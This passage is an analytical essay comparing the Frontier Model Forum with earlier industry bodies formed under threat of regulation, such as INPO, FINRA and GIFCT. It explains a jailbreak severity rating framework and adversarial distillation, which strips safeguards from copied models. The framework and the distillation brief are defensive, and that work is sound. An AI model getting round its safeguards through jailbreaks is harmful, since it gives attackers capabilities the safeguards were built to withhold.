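# The Frontier Model Forum compared with earlier industry bodies formed under threat of regulation

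## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what pressure produced it?

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum, or FMF) is a non-profit trade association for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes guidance on how to test and protect such models, supports outside research, and runs a channel for members to warn one another of threats. Members' fees fund it.

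Rival firms have set up joint bodies before, often because they expected a law, a regulator or a public backlash if they did nothing. Some of these bodies still restrain their members decades later, while others shrank or closed once the threat eased. Whether the Forum is the same kind of body depends first on why its founders created it, and enough documents survive from the summer of 2023 to form a view.

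### What the founders announced

A model here is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, computer code, images or other output. A frontier model is among the most capable of these programs. The founders' joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined the term more strictly as a large-scale machine-learning model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that covers only the next generation of models, since a model becomes an existing one once it is released.

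For membership purposes, the Forum now defines a frontier model more loosely, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on common benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A company whose newest model is half a year behind the leader's can meet this test, because the leader's model is too recent to count in the comparison. The Forum widened the definition to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

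In July 2023 the founders listed four objectives: to advance research on AI safety, including independent and standardised evaluations of what models can do; to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models; to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies; and to support uses of AI against large social problems. They planned to concentrate on the first three in the first year, starting the research with a public library of tests. For information sharing, they planned to follow the cybersecurity practice of responsible disclosure, in which a person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before making it public.

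Much of the Forum did not yet exist when the founders announced it. They promised an advisory board with diverse backgrounds and perspectives to help guide strategy, along with a charter, funding arrangements, a working group and an executive board. They also said they would consult governments and civil society within weeks on the Forum's design. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Leaders Create Industry Watchdog as Government Scrutiny Grows* (2023) called the Forum a watchdog, although the founders had announced neither inspections nor penalties.

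### The pressure of 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee and invited "regulatory interventions" by governments. Confino (2023) mentioned the testimony in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members ...*, published the day the Forum launched. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which was on course to be the first detailed set of rules for the technology. Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety for November, and Reuters (2023) reported in October that many countries were planning regulation.

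On 21 July, five days before the Forum's launch, the White House announced that seven companies had accepted voluntary safeguards brokered by the Biden administration, according to the Associated Press report *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). The seven were the Forum's four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and Amazon, Inflection and Meta.

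The text of the White House commitments is better evidence than the timing that they led to the Forum. In *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks posed by AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they could develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. Under the same commitment, such a forum could also share information about new capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and help set up technical working groups. Within a week, four of the signatories had founded the Frontier Model Forum, with most of those tasks. The last of the eight commitments was to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, with climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats as examples, and the Forum's fourth objective lists the same examples in the same order.

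The administration also said openly that it expected legislation to follow. It described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations and wrote that managing the risks of AI would require new laws and enforcement. The Forum's founders had just signed these commitments, which the companies intended to keep in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

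The companies gave other reasons. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke of companies' responsibility to keep AI safe, secure and under human control. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the technology required oversight and governance, and that the companies building the most powerful models needed to align on common ground. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the Forum to coordinate best practices and share research. These reasons reflected a real problem, since nobody in 2023 had a settled method for testing whether a model could help to build a weapon or break into a network. The White House text also treated such testing as an open area of research. Companies that share methods save effort and can compare results. But the problem existed before July 2023, so it does not explain why the companies acted when they did.

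The argument that legal pressure produced the Forum also has weaknesses. Five days is very little time for four rivals to agree on a text and a structure, so they had probably been planning the Forum while they negotiated with the White House. If so, the pledge may mention a forum because the companies already had one in mind. Pressure also doesn't explain which companies founded the Forum. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same pledge to the same administration but were not founders. The pledge allowed this, since a company could keep it by joining a forum later or by using some other mechanism.

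Pressure from Washington explains the Forum's timing and list of tasks well, but its founding membership less well. It is even weaker evidence that the founders wanted to prevent legislation, since one of them had publicly asked for some.

Sceptics told the *Financial Times* that the Forum was a way for the companies to avoid stronger government regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*. One of them, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, also objected to the attention given to fears of machines coming alive. Two weeks later, in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) compared the moment with the early years of the internet and social media, when large companies had also given assurances that they knew what was right. Griffin was vice president of public policy at Mozilla,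 which makes the Firefox browser.

Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, gave Confino a less hostile account that fits the documents better. Fagan argued that lawmakers would have to rely on the companies, because only the companies knew how their systems worked and "regulators will always be behind". The companies also needed lawmakers, because only lawmakers can put a rule in place. He expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously but still use it, and said it was up to them to prevent undue influence. On this view, the founders could benefit from the Forum without opposing a law, as long as officials consulted them when writing one.

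### The Forum as it is now

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such organisations may lobby far more freely than charities, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying, which its executive director, Chris Meserole, cited in testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee in June 2026. Meserole has led the Forum since October 2023. He previously directed work on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

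How much the policy rules out depends on what counts as lobbying. Fagan's definition includes any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking, and by that standard the Forum does lobby. In March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Response* to a request for ideas on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the US government strengthen its coordination with foreign agencies that evaluate advanced AI. Meserole's testimony to the House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), said it would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, but it advised policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones, and to clarify what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to tell each other. US disclosure law generally exempts both committee testimony and replies to an agency's public request for comment, so neither necessarily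 conflicts with the policy. Still, the Forum does take part in policy debates, and a casual reader could take the words "does not engage in lobbying" to mean that it doesn't.

The Forum describes its work under three mandates:

- to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security;
- to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security;
- to facilitate information sharing on these subjects among government, academia, civil society and industry.

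The fourth objective of 2023, on society's greatest challenges, now appears only as a phrase in the mission statement. Its wording was the closest of the objectives to the White House pledge, so the founders probably included it to honor that pledge. In 2023 the founders spoke of a wide range of potential risks, but the Forum now concentrates on threats to public safety and security, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum's current description of its governance lists an executive director and an operating board of members' representatives, but not the promised advisory board. The Forum had repeated that promise in October 2023, when it named Meserole and announced a research fund.

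The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists four workstreams under the first mandate. AI-Bio covers the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. AI-Cyber covers the use of models in hacking and in defence against it, while AI Security covers protecting the models themselves from thieves and spies. The fourth workstream covers frontier AI frameworks.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on the worst things its models might make possible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual contents. The developer names the key risks and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which a model needs closer scrutiny or stronger protection. It then tests its models against the thresholds, and adds further safeguards if a model has reached one and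 could enable serious harm without them. For instance, a developer might decide that a model able to break into well-defended networks unaided has crossed its cyber threshold, and might then block certain requests or limit access to customers it has checked. The framework also covers who inside the company makes these decisions. Every member of the Forum has published a framework. The members follow a common outline from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, another set of voluntary pledges that companies made to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

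The Forum mainly produces documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs from October 2023 to July 2026 and five technical reports from April 2025 to February 2026. The technical reports explain how to put a frontier AI framework into practice. They cover how to choose thresholds, assess capabilities, select safeguards, use outside assessors, and handle cyber risk. The briefs are shorter and cover more subjects, from measuring the computing power used in training to securing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

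In March 2025, for example, the Forum published a brief on what a developer should do with the results of testing a model for biological dangers. Publishing the results helps outsiders check the work, but may also instruct or attract people who might misuse them. The Forum proposed dividing the information into three tiers, for the public, for trusted experts only, and for the company alone. The proposal reflected preliminary thinking across the member firms.

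That tentativeness is typical. Eight of the eighteen briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles, and the Forum wrote its 2024 security brief to give a baseline of how firms were already protecting their models. What the Forum calls a best practice is therefore largely a record, in common terms, of what its members do or think they should do. This is useful to newcomers, and to officials who want to know what is normal in the industry, but it requires little of members that already follow the practice.

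### A best practice in detail: rating jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum released something more like a technical standard. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting a model to provide capabilities or information that its safeguards should withhold. Some jailbreaks have little practical use, while others could give an attacker serious hacking ability. Without a common method, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, and either may fix a minor one before a dangerous one. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks ...*, likened the method to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

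An assessor combines scores in four categories:

| Category | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker could already do? |
| Capability scope | How wide a range of harmful tasks does it unlock? |
| Ease of deployment | How readily can someone put it to use? |
| Ease of discovery | How easily can someone find or obtain it? |

A draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, with four very similar categories, shows most clearly how such a scale is calculated. The assessor scores each category and adds the scores, and the total places the jailbreak on one of five levels, from none to critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, however easy it is to find or use. A technique that works on only one software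 flaw scores zero for breadth, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential scores zero for discoverability. Assessors may raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, for instance when no repair is possible soon, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrated the method with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw then, and no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would add nothing to what an attacker can already do, and would get the lowest rating. Because the scale measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools already available, a rating can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

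Anthropic's draft preceded the Forum's framework by about four months, and their categories match so closely that the framework probably drew on the draft, though Amazon and Google DeepMind both said they had contributed to the common version. The companies had a practical reason to want a common framework after the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 earlier in 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* recounts that the shutdown came days after the model's launch, over an alleged narrow jailbreak. Anthropic hoped a shared scale would let developers and governments discuss the risk of each jailbreak in consistent terms. As in July 2023, the companies began a common project shortly after official pressure.

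The Forum wrote the framework for AI developers, security researchers and policymakers, but none of them has to follow it. The announcement does not require even the Forum's own members to rate a jailbreak, publish the rating or repair a flaw above a certain level. Of the six companies that were members in June, all but Meta supplied statements of support for the release. The Forum calls the framework preliminary and still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

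## Which earlier industry bodies are a fair comparison?

Competing companies have little reason to volunteer for common rules. Following the rules costs money, and free riders, firms that benefit from the industry's better reputation without following the rules, can undercut those that do. When rivals sometimes agree to rules anyway, scholars mainly explain it as an attempt to forestall a stricter law or to protect a shared reputation. Bodies formed for either reason can reasonably be compared with the Frontier Model Forum, but the reason affects how long we should expect a body to last.

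### Forestalling a law

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, defines self-regulation as "the provision of public goods beyond that required by law". A public good is a benefit, such as cleaner air, that people enjoy whether or not they paid for it. Lenox writes that industries adopted such environmental programmes partly to avoid costly regulation and partly to placate their critics.

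Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model of how companies can avoid regulation this way. It runs in three steps:

1. The companies choose how much restraint to adopt voluntarily.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, because people have to organise, learn the subject and lobby.
3. If the public campaigns, the political process produces a binding rule. If it doesn't, the voluntary level stands.

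Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and that campaigning for it would cost the public $30 million. If the companies do nothing, the public will campaign and come out $70 million ahead. But if the companies volunteer measures worth slightly more than $70 million to the public, the law would add less than $30 million, so the campaign would no longer be worth its cost. The public ends up slightly better off than if it had won the law, and the companies avoid the last and probably most expensive part of what the law would have required.

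The companies here keep the public out of politics by treating it well enough that it has little left to gain, whereas economists usually picture an established firm deterring a newcomer by making sure it would do badly. The companies' restraint depends on the threat of a law, though. If a change of government raised the cost of winning the law to $80 million, measures worth just over $20 million would be enough to keep the public out. A company that has already installed a filter will probably leave it in place, but an industry body's inspections are a yearly expense that members can stop paying for. A body that exists only to forestall a law should therefore weaken when the law becomes unlikely.

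Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases as the threat grew. This is useful evidence, but members of such groups may also boycott polluters or sue them, so the firms may not have been responding to the threat of regulation alone. The finding also concerns companies limiting their own emissions, which is easier than getting rivals to restrain one another.

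Lyon, one of the three economists, gave a less flattering account in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000). The paper considers agreements in which a government gives firms publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Governments may settle for these weak tools because political opposition has made a tax infeasible. If so, a voluntary agreement can be a sign that the threat of regulation was already weak. The White House commitments of July 2023 fit either account, since the administration expected legislation but no general AI bill was close to passing Congress.

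### Protecting a shared reputation

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise operating standards. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gave the first in-depth account of how the industry changed. As the title suggests, each operator was hostage to the worst-run plant in the country, because a second accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

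INPO's founders described their motives in much the same way. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), William Lee, the chairman of INPO's board, told the federal regulators that utilities now understood their "interdependence", both for safety and for nuclear energy's chance of supplying the country with power. Lee admitted that the industry had mistaken compliance with regulations for safety. Thirty years later, a utility executive named Morris told Claims Journal, in *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), that "we sink or swim together".

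The utilities also moved early. Lee dated the idea to April and May 1979, and in July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) wrote to a leader of the industry's research institute about press reports of the plan. The presidential commission on the accident did not recommend that the industry police itself until October, after the industry had begun to build INPO. Similarly, the Forum's founders had probably begun planning before they signed the White House pledge. In both cases the companies could see what officials were likely to ask for, so it is hard to separate fear of the government from other motives.

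A nuclear operator also had a financial reason to accept inspection. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering a plant from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* discusses the possibility that polluters could also save money by cutting emissions, which may be a symptom of waste. An industry body can survive without much threat of regulation when good conduct saves its members money.

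Gunningham and Rees (1997) argued that economists had largely overlooked self-regulation because they study individuals more than groups. The paper examined self-regulation from five angles, including outside pressure, the roles of the state and third parties, and what it called industrial morality, a shared sense within an industry of how a responsible company behaves. For instance, an engineer who has inspected other firms' plants may come to see a sloppy control room as a disgrace, whatever the law allows. On this view, an industry body can change what its members want as well as what they fear.

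Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the idea of a shared reputation to AI. An "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's standing, but each developer still has an incentive to take risks because it keeps the profit from a success and shares the blame for an accident. A shared reputation therefore gives companies a reason both to found an industry body and to neglect it. It may still motivate them for longer than a bill in Congress, which can fail quickly, whereas nuclear operators have had to worry about the next accident for as long as they have had reactors.

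### The bodies in the comparison

Like INPO, two other bodies began after a disaster. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following year, Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental codes. The American industry adopted it in 1988.

The oil industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 (American Petroleum Institute, 2020), a year after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission on the spill had encouraged the industry to create its own safety body, but the industry placed the Center inside the American Petroleum Institute, which is also the industry's main lobby.

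The securities dealers' association had the most official start. After the crash of 1929, Congress put stock exchanges under federal supervision, and in 1938 it allowed dealers who traded outside the exchanges to police themselves through associations. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered under that law in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

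The remaining bodies grew out of political campaigns. In 1993 American senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to create a government ratings system. The next year the games industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Between 1997 and 2000, while the Federal Trade Commission was deciding whether to ask Congress for an online privacy law, data brokers, internet companies and advertisers set up several groups that promised to protect people's data. In June 2017, after terrorist attacks in Britain and France, the two governments said they would explore penalties for platforms that left terrorist material online. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) two weeks later.

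| Body | Founded | Threat | Founders | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities dealers' association, now FINRA | 1939 | Direct federal control of dealers | Securities dealers, under a 1938 law | Regulates US brokers under federal supervision |
| INPO | 1979 | Stricter regulation and loss of public consent after Three Mile Island | US nuclear utilities | Inspects plants; every US nuclear utility belongs |
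| Responsible Care | 1985 | Public backlash and new laws after Bhopal | Canadian chemical companies | Active in dozens of countries |
| ESRB | 1994 | A government ratings system | US video game companies | Rates games for the US market |
| Online privacy groups | 1997–2000 | A federal privacy law | Data brokers, internet companies and advertisers | Several closed in the early 2000s |
| Center for Offshore Safety | 2011 | Stricter regulation after Deepwater Horizon | Oil companies, through their trade association | Active; membership is voluntary |
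| GIFCT | 2017 | European penalties for hosting terrorist content | Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube | Active as an independent non-profit |

Four of these seven cases began with a disaster or crash that the industry had caused or made worse. The Forum belongs with the other three, since no AI accident on that scale preceded it. Its founders were responding to fears about future models, and such fears may fade more easily than the memory of a meltdown. GIFCT's membership also overlaps most with the Forum's, since Microsoft, Google (which owns YouTube) and Meta (formerly Facebook) belong to both.

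### Telling a durable body from a faded one

A body counts as durable here if it still performs its main function and uses its sanctions long after the threat that created it eased. It counts as faded if, once the threat eased, it closed, lost most of its members or stopped checking them. Survival alone is a poor measure because an organisation can continue to exist long after it has stopped restraining anyone.

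INPO is an easy case. Camacho reports that, more than 46 years after its founding, every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member and follows its best practices. INPO still visits the plants, and insurers consult its practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, called its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

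The threat to nuclear operators has eased, although one could object that the Fukushima accident of 2011 revived it. The political crisis of 1979 ended long ago, and Nieh now plans to reduce federal inspections, arguing that the industry's own safety culture is strong. If INPO had existed only to hold off the regulator, its members would now have reason to cut back.

INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. In Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place presented INPO's record as a help to new entrants as well as existing members. The startups' absence doesn't mean INPO has faded, since they never belonged to it, but if they build many reactors, INPO could end up checking a smaller share of the industry.

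The Center for Offshore Safety is harder to classify. Pressure on the oil industry peaked soon after the spill, when the government made safety management systems compulsory. It eased somewhat in 2018 and 2019, when the regulator relaxed some of its later rules, but the Center does not seem to have faded. According to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), it collects safety data from members, writes guidance, and set up the process for accrediting the independent auditors the law requires. It also cut its membership fee to a nominal amount, which brought in smaller companies.

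However, a company can drill in federal waters without joining, so expulsion would do it little harm. The National Academies put the members' share of offshore production at about 60 percent in 2022. The industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits the Center with strengthening safety management and spreading good practice, but finds its voluntary data too incomplete to show how safe the industry is. The Center therefore fails the durability test on sanctions, but it doesn't meet the test for having faded either. It has lasted as a place where willing companies improve their practices, while the government handles enforcement. An AI body could easily end up in the same position.

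### The weaknesses of the comparison

Seven cases, one of them a cluster of small groups, are far too few to estimate how often such bodies succeed. They are also the ones people remember, and few people write books about bodies that stopped meeting. Rees wrote a book about INPO because its success was surprising.

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the Deepwater Horizon commission's report, describes a less familiar failure. When political opposition blocked regulation of coal ash, the toxic residue from power stations, electric utilities relied on a voluntary plan from their own waste group, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The plan had helped to prevent regulation, as in the model of Maxwell and colleagues, but the utilities had not shown the restraint that was supposed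 to come in return. The commission's other example, a voluntary programme under which investment banks assessed their own risks from 2004 to 2008, is a weaker comparison because a government agency created it.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, compare the Forum with bodies in aviation and nuclear power. They say they chose these industries because human safety is paramount in both and industry consortia were key to improving it. They draw four lessons from each industry and use them to make five recommendations for AI consortia and two for national regulators. Choosing industries where consortia had worked is reasonable for their purpose, which is to learn how a good consortium operates, but it cannot show how likely the Forum is to become one.

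The comparison has other grounds. *Changing Business as Usual* observes that self-policing tends to arise where the technology is complex, few people understand it, and the government can't match private salaries for those who do. All of this is true of frontier AI. But the commission warned that self-policing can supplement government oversight, not replace it.

AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that make a common body harder to run. A reactor may run for decades on much the same design, while AI developers replace their models within months. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats civil aviation and clinical research as useful models for AI testing, but names two problems. AI capabilities change quickly, so what an audit must assess before release keeps changing, and people disagree about what to measure far more than they do about whether a drug works or an aircraft is fit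 to fly.

Measurement is a real problem, but INPO faced a version of it too. In March 1980 its president, Eugene Wilkinson, told the regulators that the first inspections would help develop the benchmarks for judging plants in later ones. INPO then had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and was still working out its methods. It went ahead with its first visits and called them pilot evaluations. Unsettled measurement is therefore a good reason to be cautious about early results, but a weaker reason to have no inspections at all.

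Competition is probably the more serious difference. American utilities in 1979 mostly had monopolies in their own territories, so they didn't lose customers by helping a neighbour run its reactor better. The Forum's members sell similar products to the same buyers. They also compete with Chinese developers that the US government cannot regulate directly, and a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose business to a rival that has made no safety commitments. Marvin Fertel, who led the nuclear industry's lobby in 2010, acknowledged to Claims Journal that competitive issues vary between industries, though he thought some parts of the INPO model must be transferable.

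### Whether to judge the Forum as a regulator

A defender of the Forum could reject most of the comparisons in the table. FINRA and INPO set out to police their members, whereas the Forum has never claimed to be a regulator. On this view, a fairer comparison would be an engineering society that writes technical guidance, or a threat-sharing centre that isn't expected to fine its members, such as the one American banks founded in 1999 to warn one another of cyberattacks.

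The objection is right about what the Forum promised, and it would be unfair to count the lack of penalties as a broken promise. But the Forum has more than a technical role. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper on regulating frontier AI, lists it among industry efforts that can be seen as self-regulation. Lenox's definition also covers a body with no power to punish, if it gets companies to do more than the law demands. The founders also pledged to adopt shared standards as well as discuss them.

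The Frontier Model Forum looks to aviation and nuclear energy for lessons on how companies and authorities should share safety information. Others choose precedents for a narrower purpose. RAND, for example, studied seven American security compliance regimes, including nuclear, chemical and health care ones, to find ways of protecting frontier AI. Those regimes are more useful for learning how to protect a model from theft than for judging whether rival companies will hold one another to their promises.

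The right comparison therefore depends on what people want from the Forum. A company that joins to hear about new attacks can fairly judge it as a threat-sharing centre, by whether its warnings are prompt and useful. A legislator deciding whether to leave a safety problem to the industry needs to know what happens when a member refuses to cooperate, so however the Forum describes itself, INPO and FINRA are fair comparisons for that purpose.

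## Who has to join, and what does staying out cost?

No company has to join the Frontier Model Forum, and one that stays out can still build, release and sell its models. American stockbrokers, by contrast, must join FINRA, and a publisher that wants to sell a console game in American shops has little choice but to use the ESRB. An industry body can hold rivals to common rules only if the important ones belong to it, so it matters how those two bodies got their members and whether the Forum could do the same.

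### The Forum's criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three conditions for joining:

- The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models, or to deploy them at scale.
- It must have a record on safety. This means acknowledging publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The company must also show that it reviews safety throughout a model's life, that a review may delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside evaluations and research.
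- It must commit itself to the Forum's workshops and activities, and to supporting its safety work financially for at least three years.

These conditions keep out universities, charities and companies that only use AI. Large developers can meet them more easily, because a company can qualify without ever having delayed a release and decides for itself what its guidelines contain. The criteria cover only admission, with no mention of rechecking or removing members later.

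In June 2026, Meserole named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum has announced no new members since Amazon and Meta, and no departures. Meta made no statement supporting the jailbreak framework in November, but that is weak evidence that it has left. If the three-year minimum applied to Meta when it joined, its commitment runs until May 2027.

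The Forum has never announced that it refused a company, and no refusal is publicly known. In 2023 some commentators took Meta's absence as a sign that the founders had set a standard Meta would not accept, and they thought better of the Forum for it. Meta joined ten months later. It may have changed its practices to get in, or it may not have asked before. Neither side would gain from publicising a private refusal, so the membership criteria may have kept some companies out without outsiders knowing.

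### The developers outside

The most prominent American non-member is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) says that every other major frontier lab belongs to the Forum, which is true outside China and Europe. By staying out, xAI mainly loses a place in the members' information-sharing agreement. If a member discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, xAI may hear of it late or not at all. It also has no say in guidance that officials may later treat as the industry's normal practice.

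xAI has kept its access to government without joining the Forum. In testimony, Meserole pointed to May 2026 agreements under which the US government reviews models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), in late June the White House was still pressing Meta, a Forum member, to submit its models for review. In September, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, another non-member, signed White House safety commitments alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* does not list Amazon or Microsoft among the signatories.

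Forum members also don't avoid doing business with xAI, which has not joined. In October, Musk said that xAI's Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the Forum's founding members (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

Staying out of the Forum may hurt a company's reputation somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave failing grades to three companies, all outside the Forum: xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. But the Forum admits only companies that publish safety guidelines, and the index gives credit for transparency and safety frameworks, so members should do better on it whether or not the Forum has changed their behavior. Companies outside the Forum can also make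 similar promises elsewhere. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which call for a published safety framework.

The Forum is probably closed to Chinese developers in practice, although its criteria don't mention nationality. In testimony, Meserole discussed DeepSeek as part of a threat and noted accusations that it had carried out adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs at large scale and against the rival's terms of service. The resulting model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. The Forum published a brief on the practice in February 2026, and its members are unlikely to want to discuss their defences with a company they suspect of it. American export controls would complicate such a conversation in any case.

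A larger danger for Chinese developers is losing American users. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering banning or limiting such models, according to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Joining the Forum would have offered little protection, since its members disagreed about restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed an open letter against them a few days late, and Anthropic had not signed when Masnick wrote.

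Mistral and several smaller developers have joined another group, the Nemotron Coalition. Its participants, including Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, share research, data and computing power to build open models, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. A small developer short of computing power probably gets more from that than from the Forum's confidential warnings and workshops.

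### What one outsider costs the members

One developer staying out can matter a great deal, even if five others behave well. An example with invented figures shows why.

Suppose six developers finish similar models at the same time, and each expects $100 million in profit from the first month's sales. A safety body asks them to test for one more month before release, which would cost each company $10 million. The extra testing would eliminate a 1 percent chance, for each model, of an accident that would cost every company in the industry $1 billion through new laws and lost trust.

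If all six companies test, their customers simply wait a month. The chance of an accident falls by about six percentage points, which is worth $60 million to each company, and the testing costs each one $10 million. If the sixth developer stays out and releases its model at once, and half of the members' customers buy from it instead of waiting, each member loses $50 million in sales. The chance of an accident then falls by only five points, because the sixth model is untested.

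| Compared with no testing at all | All six test | Five test, the sixth ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing to each member | $10 million | $10 million |
| Sales each member loses to the sixth developer | None | $50 million |
| Expected accident losses each company avoids | $60 million | $50 million |
| Result for each member | $50 million gain | $10 million loss |
| Result for the sixth developer | $50 million gain | $300 million gain |

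The testing is worth several times its cost if every company takes part. But if one stays out, the members end up worse off than if nobody had tested, even though the testing works just as well on each model. The free rider takes $250 million in sales from its rivals and gets another $50 million in safety benefits that they paid for. Any of the five members could do the same by leaving, so the agreement may not last long.

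The members still gain if fewer than 40 percent of customers switch, so an outsider with a poor model does them little harm. The sixth developer makes $300 million outside and $50 million inside, so joining is the better choice only if staying out costs it more than $250 million.

Companies do complain of this problem. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, saying it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas also says OpenAI cut its pre-release testing time under similar pressure. But Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest competitors, and both belong to the Forum, so bringing in xAI would not have protected either from the other. The Forum would also need binding rules to do that.

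### How the law made brokers join

The Maloney Act of 1938, which allowed securities dealers to police themselves, gave them a financial incentive to join an association but did not require them to. An association registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could forbid its members to give outside dealers better prices than they gave the general public. The dealers' association that preceded FINRA adopted such a rule.

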